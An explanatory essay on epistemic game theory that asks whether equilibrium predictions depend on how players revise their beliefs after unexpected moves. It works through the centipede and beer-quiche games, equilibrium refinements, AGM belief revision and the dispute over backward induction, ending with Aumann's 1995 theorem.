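# Do equilibrium predictions depend on how players revise their beliefs?

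## Games, expectations and surprises: the basic ideas

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. The participants, called players, can be people, firms, animals or computer programs. Each player has a set of actions and a numerical payoff for every possible outcome. A solution concept is a rule for predicting behaviour in any game. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. Since the 1980s, a branch of the field called epistemic game theory has examined what players would have to believe about one another for such predictions to hold.

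Most equilibrium predictions start from the game itself (who moves when, and for what payoffs) and the claim that the players are rational, meaning that each maximises her expected payoff given her beliefs. This may not be enough in a game that lasts longer than one move, because a player can see an opponent do something she was certain he would not do, and she must then revise her beliefs about him. Predictions sometimes, but not always, depend on how players make these revisions, and we need some terms to tell the cases apart.

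### Games played in stages

A game played in stages has the shape of a tree. Play begins at the root. At each branching point, or node, one player picks a branch, and every path ends in an outcome with a payoff for each player. A player does not always know which node she is at. If her opponent has made a hidden choice between left and right, she cannot tell the node after "left" from the node after "right", so the two nodes together form one *information set*. An information set is a point in the game where a player may have to move, described by what she has observed so far. In a game of perfect information, such as chess, every information set contains a single node.

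The standard example in this literature is the centipede game, which Rosenthal introduced in 1981. The three-move version here comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). Player A moves first and can stop the game (O1) or continue (I1). If she continues, player B can stop (O2) or continue (I2). If he continues as well, A makes one last choice between O3 and I3, and the game ends either way. It helps to read O as "out" and I as "in". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* lists the payoffs:

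| How the game ends | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at once (O1) | 1 | 1 |
| B stops (O2) | 0 | 2 |
| A stops at the last move (O3) | 4 | 1 |
| Nobody stops (I3) | 3 | 3 |

A *strategy* is a complete plan that names an action at every information set where the player might have to move. Player A therefore has four strategies, O1O3, O1I3, I1O3 and I1I3, while B has two, O2 and I2. Oddly, O1O3 names an action at A's last move even though her first move guarantees that she will never get there. A *reduced strategy* omits actions at information sets that the player's own earlier choices rule out, so A has three reduced strategies, O1, I1O3 and I1I3.

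A's strategy can include the choice O3 even if she has already ended the game before reaching it. *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, a handbook chapter by Bonanno (2015), considers two readings of that choice. It could be a claim about what A would do if play got that far, or it could be B's conjecture about what A would do, in which case part of "A's strategy" describes B's beliefs. Bonanno thinks a model should represent A's behaviour and B's conjecture separately. Reduced strategies do not remove the difficulty, because one player's choice can also rule out another's. If A stops at once, B's plan to play O2 is as hypothetical as A's O3.

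### Backward induction

*Backward induction* solves a game from its last moves to its first, assuming a best choice at every step. In the centipede game it takes three steps.

1. At the last move A compares 4 from O3 with 3 from I3. She stops.
2. At the middle move B compares 2 from O2 with what I2 would bring him. Since A would then stop, I2 brings him 1. He stops.
3. At the first move A compares 1 from O1 with what I1 would bring her. Since B would then stop, I1 brings her 0. She stops.

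The result is the pair (O1O3, O2), and each player gets 1, although both would have gotten 3 if neither had ever stopped. If everyone acts as predicted, play reaches only the first node, and the other two are called *off-path*.

Yet the argument depends entirely on what would happen at the off-path nodes. A stops at once because of what B would do, and B would stop because of what he expects A to do at the end. He would have to expect this just after A had continued, contrary to the backward-induction prediction. Game theorists long disputed whether the players' rationality is enough to justify his expectation.

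### Two weaker predictions

The pair (O1O3, O2) is a Nash equilibrium. If B is going to stop, A does best to stop first, and if A stops first, nothing B plans can change his payoff. For the same reasons, (O1I3, O2) is also a Nash equilibrium, even though I3 would give A a payoff of 3 instead of 4. Nash equilibrium compares strategies by the payoffs they actually lead to, so a bad plan for a node that is never reached does not lower the player's payoff.

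*Rationalizability*, which Bernheim and Pearce proposed independently in 1984, asks for less. It keeps every strategy that can survive when players are rational and believe, at every level, that the others are rational, but it does not assume that their expectations are correct. For games in which the players choose simultaneously there is a simple way to compute it. Remove every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do (a strictly dominated strategy), then look at the smaller game and repeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the procedure with this game, where Ann picks the row and Bob picks the column:

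| | Bob plays l | Bob plays c | Bob plays r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays x** | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| **Ann plays y** | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 3, Bob 3 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| **Ann plays z** | Ann 0, Bob 4 | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |

Bob gets a higher payoff from l than from r in every row, so we can eliminate r. Ann's only reason to play z was the 4 in the r column. Without that column, x gives her a higher payoff than z in every remaining column, so we can eliminate z too. No other action can be eliminated. One of the four remaining combinations is (y, l), in which Ann expected c and Bob expected x. Both were wrong, but each was rational and could believe that the other was too. The only Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes are (x, l) and (y, c).

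Applied to whole strategies in the centipede game, the same procedure removes only I1I3. (A player who picks O1 a quarter of the time and I1O3 otherwise gets 0.25 instead of 0 against one of B's strategies, and 3.25 instead of 3 against the other.) So A can rationally continue if she thinks B will continue with a probability of at least one quarter, since a one-in-four chance of 4 is worth the 1 she gives up. She can believe this of a rational B, because a B who is certain that A will stop at once expects never to use his plan, and so may as well plan to continue as to stop.

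That last step is questionable. Once A has continued, B has to decide whether to carry out his plan. His decision depends on what he now believes about A, and he had believed that A would not continue.

### Updating and belief revision

Suppose first that B had some doubt. Before play he gives probability 0.6 to A's stopping at once, 0.3 to I1O3 and 0.1 to I1I3. A continues. B now applies conditional probability, which is what Bayes' rule amounts to here:

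P(I1O3 given that A continued) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75

So he thinks A is 75% likely to stop at the last move and 25% likely to continue. Continuing is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 to him and stopping is worth 2, so he stops. He revised his beliefs by *updating*, which means changing beliefs by conditional probability after an event that had positive probability. His initial beliefs determined his later ones, so an outsider who knew his initial beliefs could have worked out the later ones.

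Now suppose B was certain that A would stop at once, so he gave probability 1 to O1 and probability 0 to both I1O3 and I1I3. If A continues, the same formula gives 0 / (0 + 0), which is undefined. Any way of dividing B's belief between I1O3 and I1I3 is then compatible with what he thought before.

Treating certainty as the limit of near-certainty does not help either. Suppose B initially gives O1 probability 0.998 and each of the other two plans 0.001. After A continues, B finds those two plans equally likely. If he instead starts with 0.0019 on I1O3 and 0.0001 on the other plan, he finds I1O3 95% likely after A continues. In both cases, the two small probabilities can shrink towards zero while their ratio stays the same. In the limit, B is certain of O1 in both cases, so his initial beliefs no longer determine the ratio.

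*Belief revision* is the forming of new beliefs after an event of this kind, one that had probability zero. The player must bring something further to it. One way to write that down, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from work by Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, is a ranked list of hypotheses. B's primary hypothesis is that A stops at once. His secondary hypothesis, which he treats as infinitely less likely, comes into force only when the primary one has failed. Take two versions of B:

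- The secondary hypothesis of the first B puts 0.8 on I1O3 and 0.2 on I1I3. Continuing is worth 1.4 to him, so he stops.
- The secondary hypothesis of the second B puts 0.3 on I1O3 and 0.7 on I1I3. Continuing is worth 2.4 to him, so he continues.

Before the first move, the two Bs have the same beliefs about A, the same payoffs and the same standard of rationality. They act differently after the surprise, and if A knows which B she faces, she acts differently at the start. The second B is not obviously making a mistake. He has watched A do one thing he thought a rational player would not do, and he suspects she is about to do another.

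A player's *revision rule* describes how her beliefs change after every possible observation, expected or not, so it covers both updating and belief revision. Bonanno models it as a function that takes a hypothesis and returns the situations the player would then consider possible. He imposes four conditions. The new beliefs must be consistent, and they must accept the hypothesis. Third, if the hypothesis fits the player's initial beliefs, she keeps exactly those of her initial possibilities that agree with it. The fourth condition extends this to later news. If a more specific hypothesis fits what she would believe after a broader one, she narrows those beliefs in the same way. The probabilistic counterpart is the *chain rule*, which requires later beliefs to follow from earlier ones by conditional probability whenever the earlier beliefs gave the later point positive probability. These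 conditions therefore return a surprised player to ordinary updating once she has formed new beliefs, but they don't determine which new beliefs she forms.

### Knowing one's own beliefs

*Introspection* is a player's knowledge of her own beliefs. It usually includes both positive introspection (if she believes something, she believes that she believes it) and negative introspection (if she does not believe something, she believes that she does not). Nearly every model in the field assumes introspection. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) regard it as no real restriction, since "it is tautologous that one knows what one's beliefs are".

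*Full introspection* is more demanding, because it also includes knowing what one would believe after events one now thinks impossible. Under Bonanno's four conditions, the two senses differ only when news contradicts a player's beliefs, so that she has to revise them rather than update them. A player who knows her initial beliefs can work out how she would respond to any news that fits them, because the conditions determine the response. They don't determine her response to news that contradicts her beliefs, and they don't imply that she knows what it would be. B could be certain that A will stop, know that he is certain, and still not know which of the two reactions above he would have if A didn't stop. He could even be wrong about it, as people sometimes are when a shock leads them to conclusions they would not have predicted.

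### The baseline: one move and no surprises

Belief revision plays no role in one case studied by Aumann and Brandenburger, who ask what players must know to reach a Nash equilibrium in games where each player acts once, without seeing what the others do. If every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows which actions the others are choosing, then their actions form a Nash equilibrium, because each player is making a best reply to what the others do, as the definition requires. The players don't need to believe that anyone else is rational.

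Players rarely know each other's actions in advance, so the main results concern *conjectures*. A player's conjecture is her probability distribution over the other players' actions. Something is *mutually known* if every player knows it, and *commonly known* if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The theorem for two players states that if the payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures are all mutually known, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

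The proof involves two players, Rowena and Colin. Colin knows that Rowena is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him. He therefore gives positive probability only to actions of hers that are best replies to that conjecture. The same argument applies with the players exchanged. Every action that either player expects with positive probability is thus a best reply to the other's conjecture, as a Nash equilibrium in probabilities requires.

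The theorem concerns what the players expect, and their actual moves can still fail to coordinate. In one coordination game, Ann and Bob each receive 2 if they play (u, l), 1 if they play (d, r), and 0 otherwise. If Ann thinks l has probability 1/3 and Bob thinks the same of u, each is indifferent between their two actions. Their conjectures are in equilibrium, but Ann may play u while Bob plays r, and both would then receive 0.

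With three or more players, two players may disagree about what a third will do, so Aumann and Brandenburger add a common prior (all differences in the players' probabilities come from differences in information) and common knowledge of the conjectures. They show by examples that one cannot drop these conditions or weaken them much.

Even for two players, this is a lot to know. Rationality alone, even when it is common knowledge, leads only to rationalizability. Adding knowledge of the players' conjectures leads to Nash equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate how a player could have this knowledge with a car buyer who knows the statistics on customers' bargaining that the salesman uses to form his expectations, though they add that they do not want to make too much of the story. Players might also learn each other's conjectures over many rounds of play.

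These strong assumptions concern only what the players believe at one moment. They do not need to cover belief revision, because each player chooses only once, before any observation can contradict her beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger use "know" to mean "give probability 1 to", so a player can be certain and mistaken. This causes no problem when she chooses only once, but in a game played in stages she may discover her mistake while she still has a move to make.

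The centipede game illustrates the problem. Suppose A and B choose whole strategies in advance, as if the game had a single move. Suppose also that B is certain of O1I3, A is certain of O2, and all the conditions of the two-player theorem hold, so the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. B plans to stop even though he believes A would pass up the 4 at the end, which means B would get 3 by continuing and only 2 by stopping. His plan still counts as rational because the theorem's test of rationality uses his beliefs before A moves, when he is sure that his turn will never come.

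## Equilibrium refinements and the belief after an unexpected move, from 1975

The natural fix is to test a plan at every point where a player might have to act, including those he never expects to reach. A *refinement* of Nash equilibrium is a stricter definition that excludes some Nash equilibria, and the refinements for games played in stages all apply this test in some form. Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, says they aim to exclude plans that are not best replies at points "not supposed to occur in equilibrium".

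The test requires a belief, but Bayes' rule determines one only at points the players expect to reach. Each refinement therefore has to add an assumption about what a surprised player believes.

### Subgame perfection

Reinhard Selten proposed the earliest of these refinements in 1965. It makes such an assumption without mentioning beliefs. A *subgame* is a part of the tree that starts at a node the moving player can identify, contains everything that follows, and does not cut through any information set. Strategies form a *subgame perfect equilibrium* if they are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play reaches it. In the centipede game, A's last move is a subgame, and O3 is the only best choice in it. That removes (O1I3, O2) and leaves the backward-induction pair (O1O3, O2).

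The assumption requires B, at the middle move, to be certain that A will follow her equilibrium strategy from then on, even though she has just departed from it. The second B of the previous section, who took one surprising move as a sign of another, does not satisfy this assumption.

Subgame perfection also rules out little when a player cannot tell which node he is at. Suppose A can stay out of a market or enter it with one of two products, L and R, and B, who is already there, sees only whether she has entered. If she enters, he can start a price war, which gives him −1, or share the market, which gives him 0 against L and 1 against R. A gets 0 if she stays out, −1 in a price war and 2 if B shares. "A stays out, B plans a price war" is a Nash equilibrium, even though a price war is worse for B than sharing whichever product A brings. It is also subgame perfect, because B's information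 set has two nodes and so the only subgame is the whole game. To rule it out, one has to require that B hold some belief about the product and choose a best reply to that belief.

### Trembles and sequential equilibrium

In 1975 Selten supplied the belief after an unexpected move by assuming that players make mistakes, or "tremble", so that every action at every information set has at least a small probability. Play can then reach every information set, and conditional probability determines the beliefs there. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a *perfect equilibrium* (often "trembling-hand perfect") if some sequence of trembling strategies converges to it and each player's equilibrium choices are best replies to every member of the sequence.

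Trembles turn belief revision into updating. Suppose A is supposed to stay out of the market but enters by mistake, with probability ε for product L and kε for product R. When B sees her enter, his belief in L is

ε / (ε + kε) = 1 / (1 + k)

B's belief depends only on the ratio of the small probabilities, as in the near-certainty example of the previous section, and k can be any positive number. If the mistake towards R has probability ε² instead, B becomes certain of L in the limit. The method always gives B a belief, but that belief depends on which trembles the analyst chooses.

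In a model with trembles, an unexpected move is a mistake. Trembles are independent across information sets, so a mistake now is no evidence about what the same player will do later. In the centipede game, B therefore still expects A to stop at the last move even after she has failed to stop at the first.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson brought the beliefs into the open in 1982. Their solution is an *assessment*, a pair (σ, μ) in which σ lists the strategies and μ gives, for each information set, a probability for each of its nodes. An assessment is a *sequential equilibrium* if it meets two conditions:

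- *Sequential rationality.* At every information set, the player's strategy from there on maximises her expected payoff, given μ and the others' strategies.
- *Consistency.* There is a sequence of strategy profiles σ¹, σ², σ³ and so on, each giving every action positive probability, such that σⁿ converges to σ and μⁿ converges to μ. Here μⁿ(h) is the probability of reaching node h under σⁿ divided by the probability of reaching the information set that contains h.

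Sequential equilibrium is slightly weaker than perfect equilibrium, because strategies must be best replies only in the limit, not against the trembles themselves. The assumption about surprises is nearly the same in both. One sequence of trembles generates all the beliefs, so the players share a single theory of mistakes, but the definition doesn't restrict how likely one mistake is relative to another.

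Bonanno (2015) raises two objections to consistency in a textbook. It is typically hard to show that an equilibrium is sequential, and the definition relies on a topological condition (the convergence of a sequence) "whose interpretation is not clear". The condition does not describe how a player forms a belief about her opponent.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Many applications use a simpler concept, *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* (PBE), which drops the sequence, keeps sequential rationality, and requires beliefs to obey Bayes' rule where the rule applies. In a *signalling game*, a sender who knows her own *type* takes an action, and a receiver who sees the action but not the type responds. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the standard definition of PBE for these games in three parts. Every type of sender chooses an action that is best for her, given how the receiver will respond.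 After an action that some type takes in equilibrium, the receiver makes a best reply to the belief that Bayes' rule yields. After any other action, he makes a best reply to some belief, which can be any belief.

In more complicated games, it is less clear where Bayes' rule should apply. Applying it only at information sets that play reaches gives *weak sequential equilibrium*, which, as Bonanno points out, does not even refine subgame perfection. The game may contain a subgame that nobody expects to enter. In that subgame, one player's strategy may be to go left while the next player to move is certain that she went right. Weak sequential equilibrium allows this mismatch, but subgame perfection does not. Several competing definitions of PBE address this problem, and they differ in how consistent beliefs after different unexpected moves must be with one another.

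### Beer and quiche

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps published the best-known test case in 1987. It is a signalling game with a story that a blog post on their paper, *Cho and Kreps* (2013), calls "annoyingly ridiculous". The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and she has either beer or quiche for breakfast. The receiver watches her eat and then decides whether to challenge her to a duel. A strong sender prefers beer and a weak one prefers quiche. The sender gets 1 for eating the breakfast she prefers and a further 2 if she avoids a duel:

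| | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong sender** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Weak sender** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The receiver wants to duel a weak sender and leave a strong one alone. If he gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one, he is willing to duel only if he thinks the probability that the sender is weak is at least 1/2.

In one equilibrium both types have beer. The receiver learns nothing from breakfast, so he still thinks the sender is 90% likely to be strong, and he does not duel. A strong sender gets 3 and could not do better. A weak sender gets 2, and she would get 3 from quiche if it did not lead to a duel. So the equilibrium holds only if the receiver would duel with probability at least 1/2 after seeing quiche. In the other equilibrium both types have quiche and there is again no duel. The weak sender gets 3 and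 could not do better. The strong sender gets 2 and would switch to beer unless the receiver would duel with probability at least 1/2 after seeing it.

Each equilibrium therefore depends on what the receiver would think after a breakfast he was certain he would not see. In both cases he has to think the sender is weak with probability at least 1/2. Trembles can always deliver this. If a weak sender has the unexpected breakfast by mistake with probability w, and a strong sender with probability s, then the receiver's belief that she is weak is

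0.1w / (0.1w + 0.9s)

which is at least 1/2 whenever w is at least nine times s. Kreps and Wilson's definition allows any ratio, so both equilibria are sequential. They are perfect in Selten's sense as well: if the receiver is confident that the deviator is weak, every choice is strictly better than its alternative, and small trembles do not change that.

The belief required when quiche is the surprise is easier to accept than the one required when beer is. In the first case, the receiver suspects the type who likes quiche. In the second, he has to think that a weak sender, who dislikes beer, is at least nine times as likely as a strong one to have drunk it. A receiver who drew no conclusion from the surprise would still put the chance of a weak sender at 10%, so he would not duel, and neither equilibrium would hold. The game, the payoffs and the players' rationality are the same throughout,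 so the predictions differ only because the revision rule does.

### Restricting the belief

Cho and Kreps's *intuitive criterion* excludes the stranger of the two beliefs. It applies to an action that no type takes in equilibrium. If even the most favourable response that the receiver could justify by some belief would leave a type worse off than in the equilibrium, the receiver must give that type probability zero after seeing the action. The equilibrium fails the criterion if some remaining type would then be sure to gain from the action.

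This reasoning eliminates the quiche equilibrium but not the beer equilibrium. In the quiche equilibrium, a weak sender gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, while a strong sender gets 2 and could get 3 from beer. A receiver who sees beer must therefore conclude that the sender is strong, and does not duel, so a strong sender gains by ordering beer. In the beer equilibrium, a strong sender gets 3 and could get at most 2 from quiche, so the receiver attributes quiche to a weak sender and duels. A weak sender who ordered quiche would then get 1 instead of 2, so neither type gains by switching.

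Cho and Kreps justified the idea informally. A sender who makes a surprising move could tell the receiver that only types who can gain from the move would have a reason to make it, so the receiver should believe the sender is one of them. Wolitzky reports an objection, known as the Stiglitz critique, that if players can make such speeches, the model of the game should include the speeches and the conclusions players draw from them. The criterion also assumes that a surprising move was deliberate, an idea used more widely under the name forward induction, whereas Selten's trembles treat the move as an accident.

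It is also unclear how tightly to restrict beliefs after an unexpected action. Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, add a further restriction and call the result *divine equilibrium*. Under D1, a stronger condition from the same line of work, the receiver gives a type probability zero if some other type would strictly gain from the unexpected action under every response that would leave the first type no worse off. In the classic model where workers use education to signal ability, D1 selects a single outcome for any number of ability levels, while the intuitive criterion does so for two levels but not for three.

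Wolitzky gives an example in which D1 and an even stricter condition, "never a weak best response", lead to different predictions. A firm of high, medium or low quality decides whether to hire a worker, who wants to match his effort to the firm's quality. In one equilibrium no firm hires, because the worker would take an offer as a sign of low quality and hardly work. D1 permits that belief because neither of the better firms on its own is keen to hire in every case where the low-quality firm is willing. The stricter condition forbids it because in every such case at least one of the two is keen. The prediction that no firm hires therefore depends on which condition the analyst chooses, and it is hard to see what about the firm or the worker would settle that choice.

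Wolitzky describes a 2021 model by Tommaso Denti that reaches the beer equilibrium without relying on beliefs after an unexpected move. In this model, the receiver must incur a small cost to observe the sender's breakfast. He would never incur it to detect a breakfast that nobody eats, so he cannot deter the sender from that breakfast by threatening to duel, and the quiche equilibrium, which depends on this threat, fails. In every PBE of this version, the strong sender has beer. The weak sender usually does too when the cost is small, and almost always does as the cost approaches zero. This result makes the beer prediction more credible than the intuitive criterion alone would, although the two approaches do not agree in every game.

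### Writing the assumption down: the AGM theory

The restrictions so far were made for particular kinds of game. Philosophers and computer scientists had meanwhile developed a general theory of how to revise beliefs, named AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Bonanno (2011) applies it to games in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part II*. The theory describes beliefs as a set of accepted sentences, without probabilities, and has eight postulates. Six correspond to the four conditions on a revision rule in the previous section: the new beliefs are consistent, they include the new information, they keep the earlier beliefs if the information is compatible with them, and the same holds when more specific information follows. The other two require that the player believe whatever follows logically from her beliefs, and that logically equivalent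 pieces of information lead to the same new beliefs.

The postulates require a player's reactions to different surprises to be consistent with one another, but like those four conditions, they do not determine what she should believe after a surprise. When there are finitely many possibilities, her revisions satisfy the postulates exactly when she behaves as if she had ranked all the possibilities by plausibility and, on learning something, believed that the truth was among the most plausible possibilities compatible with it. This ranking is her *plausibility order*.

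In a game, the possibilities are the histories, the sequences of moves that lead to each node. In Bonanno's example, the last of four players initially believes that the other three will choose a, c and e, which would leave her with no move. If she gets to move at one of her two information sets, she still believes that the first two chose a and c, and gives up only her belief about the third. At the other, she concludes that the first player chose b. Both revisions follow from a single ranking of the histories that existed before play began.

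An assessment is *AGM-consistent* if one plausibility order fits both its strategies and its beliefs. In this order, adding an action to a history can never make the history more plausible. A strategy assigns positive probability to exactly those actions that leave the plausibility unchanged, and a player assigns positive probability to exactly the most plausible nodes in her information set.

In the quiche equilibrium, the receiver can give positive probability to a weak sender after seeing beer only if he considers "weak, and had beer" at least as plausible as "strong, and had beer". The intuitive criterion requires the strong beer drinker to be strictly more plausible. Someone who doubts the quiche equilibrium can therefore identify the comparison she rejects, which is much harder to do with a sequence of vanishing mistakes. If the receiver finds the two histories equally plausible, he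 must give both positive probability, but the plausibility ranking does not determine whether the weak sender gets the probability of 1/2 that the equilibrium requires.

The AGM postulates concern one person, so they allow each player to have her own order. To obtain an AGM-consistent assessment, Bonanno must also assume that a single order can represent all the players' revisions. He calls this order a common prior, by analogy with shared initial probabilities. Players who share it agree on how to interpret even events they all consider impossible. Wolitzky notes that, similarly, under the standard definitions a sender who deviates knows what the receiver will believe afterwards. She would have no obvious way to learn this, since nobody deviates in equilibrium.

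In *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, Bonanno (2010) uses the idea to define perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) for any game, as an assessment that is sequentially rational, AGM-consistent and compatible with Bayes' rule. In strength, PBE lies between subgame perfect and sequential equilibrium. In *Part II*, Bonanno (2014) identifies the further restrictions on the plausibility order and the probabilities under which a PBE is also a sequential equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson's consistency is therefore a particular policy of belief revision, and one can state it without limits of sequences.

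A computer can also check an explicit condition. This is why Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) adopt Bonanno's definition in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. They find Kreps and Wilson's consistency unintuitive and hard to verify, and the weaker alternatives too vague about unreached parts of the tree. They adapt counterfactual regret minimization, a standard algorithm that looks for a Nash equilibrium by playing a game against itself many times and, at each information set, shifting towards the actions that would have done better. Their version, PBE-CFR, also keeps a belief for every information set, measures regret given that belief, and enforces AGM-consistency.

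For two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Konicki and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a sequentially rational solution. For other two-player games, they report only experimental results, with good approximations at a reasonable running time on two classes of game. They also used the algorithm in a method that builds a simplified model of a complicated game from simulations, adding strategies step by step. Models built with PBE were better than those built with unrefined Nash equilibrium when the game had a complex information structure. So beliefs about unreached points can matter in practice, at least for deciding which strategies to explore next. However, the algorithm is designed to find any PBE, not to select among them, and both equilibria of the beer and quiche game meet Bonanno's definition.

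### Does rationality supply the revision rule?

One might hope that common knowledge of rationality would do the choosing. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, show that it does not. They replace Selten's sequence of trembles with a single set of strategies in which unexpected actions have *infinitesimal* probability, that is, a positive probability smaller than every ordinary positive number. Such numbers can be divided by one another, so conditional probability is defined after every surprise. For finite games in which players forget nothing, Halpern and Moses then prove three equivalences:

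- A set of strategies is a perfect equilibrium exactly when some infinitesimally close version of it is compatible with common knowledge that every single action is a best reply.
- It is a quasi-perfect equilibrium, a variant due to Eric van Damme, exactly when the same holds for each player's whole remaining plan.
- It is part of a sequential equilibrium exactly when the same holds for best replies up to an infinitesimal loss.

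Many different versions are infinitesimally close to the same equilibrium. The choice among them makes only an infinitesimal difference to what players believe on the expected path but, as Halpern and Moses stress, completely determines their beliefs off it. The beer and quiche equilibria both pass this test, each with its own choice of infinitesimals. Players are equally rational in both equilibria, and their rationality is common knowledge among them.

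An earlier paper by the same pair, *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, makes the point in another way. Every player follows one simple program: if you believe you are about to do something, and believe you would do no better with anything else, do it. When players use the program to choose whole strategies, it yields Nash equilibrium if they share a prior under which their choices are independent, and rationalizability if their priors may differ. When they use it to choose each move, it yields sequential equilibrium if the shared prior gives every possibility at least an infinitesimal probability. The program, which represents rationality, is essentially the same in each case, and the solution concepts differ in what the players believe when they start to run it.

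Cristina Bicchieri had argued in 1988 that game theorists needed to explain where these beliefs come from. Theorists usually call players' expectations rational when they are correct, without explaining how the players came to have correct ones. This may do little harm when a game has only one equilibrium. When it has several, different expectations would each be correct if everyone held them, and no player can be certain which of them the others attribute to her. The theory then has to model how players form their beliefs. In Bicchieri's model, each player has a theory of counterfactuals, or views about what would be the case if something happened that will not happen. Players use these theories to narrow down the possible equilibria. If they all had the same theory, their beliefs would eventually converge.

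In the breakfast game, the relevant counterfactual is "if the sender had ordered beer, she would have been strong". If the receiver accepts it and the sender knows that he does, they cannot sustain the quiche equilibrium. But Bicchieri's conclusion depends on the players sharing a theory of counterfactuals. That assumption is close to what Bonanno later called a common prior, and it needs an explanation as much as the shared expectations did.

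Bicchieri (1993), in *Counterfactuals, Belief Changes, and Equilibrium Refinements*, observes that an equilibrium may be stable under one interpretation of a deviation and unstable under another, and that the literature on refinements has no general criterion for choosing between interpretations. She proposes that, among the interpretations that fit the unexpected move, players choose the one that requires them to give up as little useful information as possible. This ranks the interpretations by plausibility, and so ranks the refinements that rely on them. Players could then arrive at the same interpretation separately, but only if they agree on which information is useful.

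Holt's (1993) working paper, *Coherent Belief Revision and Equilibrium Selection in Games*, builds the revision rule into the game model. Holt concludes that how players revise their beliefs generally determines which of the possible equilibria they reach. With enough mutual knowledge of rationality, her model leads to sequential equilibria, in particular ones that satisfy forward induction. Without it, players who are each sequentially rational can settle on outcomes that are not Nash equilibria, because their beliefs about one another need not be correct. She explored these models numerically, so the results are less general than a theorem would be. One of her aims was to make precise a complaint, current at the time, that the reasoning behind backward induction is paradoxical.

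## The dispute over backward induction, 1987 to 2001

The dispute concerns games of perfect information. A surprised player in such a game always knows which node he is at, and only has to predict what his opponent will do next. Under backward induction, he predicts this by assuming that everyone will choose rationally from then on. In 1987 Ken Binmore questioned whether even common knowledge of rationality justifies that assumption, and over the next few years Cristina Bicchieri, Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny developed the doubt into a paradox. Samet (1993), in *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, calls these the simplest of games but observes that "opinions diverge widely" about them.

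### One level of knowledge too many

In the centipede game, backward induction has each player stop at every move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the argument for A's stopping at once needs only a few levels of knowledge:

1. Each player is rational.
2. B knows this about A.
3. A knows this about B.
4. A also knows that the second item is true.

At the last move, a rational A takes 4 instead of 3, whatever she believes about B. Since B knows that she is rational, he expects this and stops at the middle move to get 2 instead of 1. A knows that B is rational and that he knows she is, so she expects him to stop there, and she stops at once.

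Under these four assumptions, if A unexpectedly continues, B can explain her move without giving up his belief that she is rational. He can suppose that she doubts his rationality, or that she doesn't realise he knows about hers. He still expects her to take the 4, and he still stops.

At the next level, B also knows what A knows, namely the third and fourth items on the list. He can go through A's reasoning and conclude that she will stop at once, so he knows that he will never have to move. If she continues anyway, something he thought he knew must be false. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, consider the two explanations available to him, that A moved irrationally or that she did not have the beliefs about him that he thought she had. Either way, rationality is not common knowledge at the node where B has to choose.

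Common knowledge of rationality includes this extra level and infinitely many more. It therefore implies that play cannot reach the middle node, yet the argument for A stopping depends on what B would do there. The argument works when the players know less about each other's rationality, but seems to undermine itself when they know more.

Critics drew two different conclusions. Bicchieri, Basu and Reny argued that common knowledge of rationality is incoherent at nodes off the backward-induction path. Reny concluded in 1992 that such common knowledge can hold throughout a game only in trivial cases, where the backward-induction path passes through every node. Binmore, and Bicchieri in another paper, argued instead that players can have common knowledge of rationality before the game begins, but that a deviation may change what they expect from one another, and the prospect of this change may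 make the deviation worthwhile.

*Grappling With the Centipede* (1998) gives the objection that had become standard by then. Backward induction requires the players to expect rational choices at every node, and also to expect that everyone will keep this confidence even at nodes that only irrational play could reach. The second expectation is an assumption about belief revision, and it does not seem to follow from the definition of rationality.

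### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) contains the theorem and a full proof.

The model consists of a set of *states*, each of which assigns a complete strategy to every player, including choices at nodes that play will not reach. For each player, the states are divided into groups. She can tell which group contains the true state, but not which state in that group is the true one. She *knows* a claim if it holds in every state of that group. Since the true state is always in the group, she cannot know anything false. Aumann also assumes that each player knows her own strategy.

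A player is *substantively rational* if, at each of her nodes, she does not know that some other strategy would give her more from that node onwards. This includes nodes that her own earlier choices rule out. Aumann's theorem applies to finite games of perfect information without *relevant ties*, which means that a player who moves at a node is never indifferent between two outcomes that could follow it. The centipede game qualifies even though B gets 1 in two of its four outcomes, since only one of those two can follow his move. The theorem states that if substantive rationality is common knowledge in such a game, the players have their backward-induction strategies.

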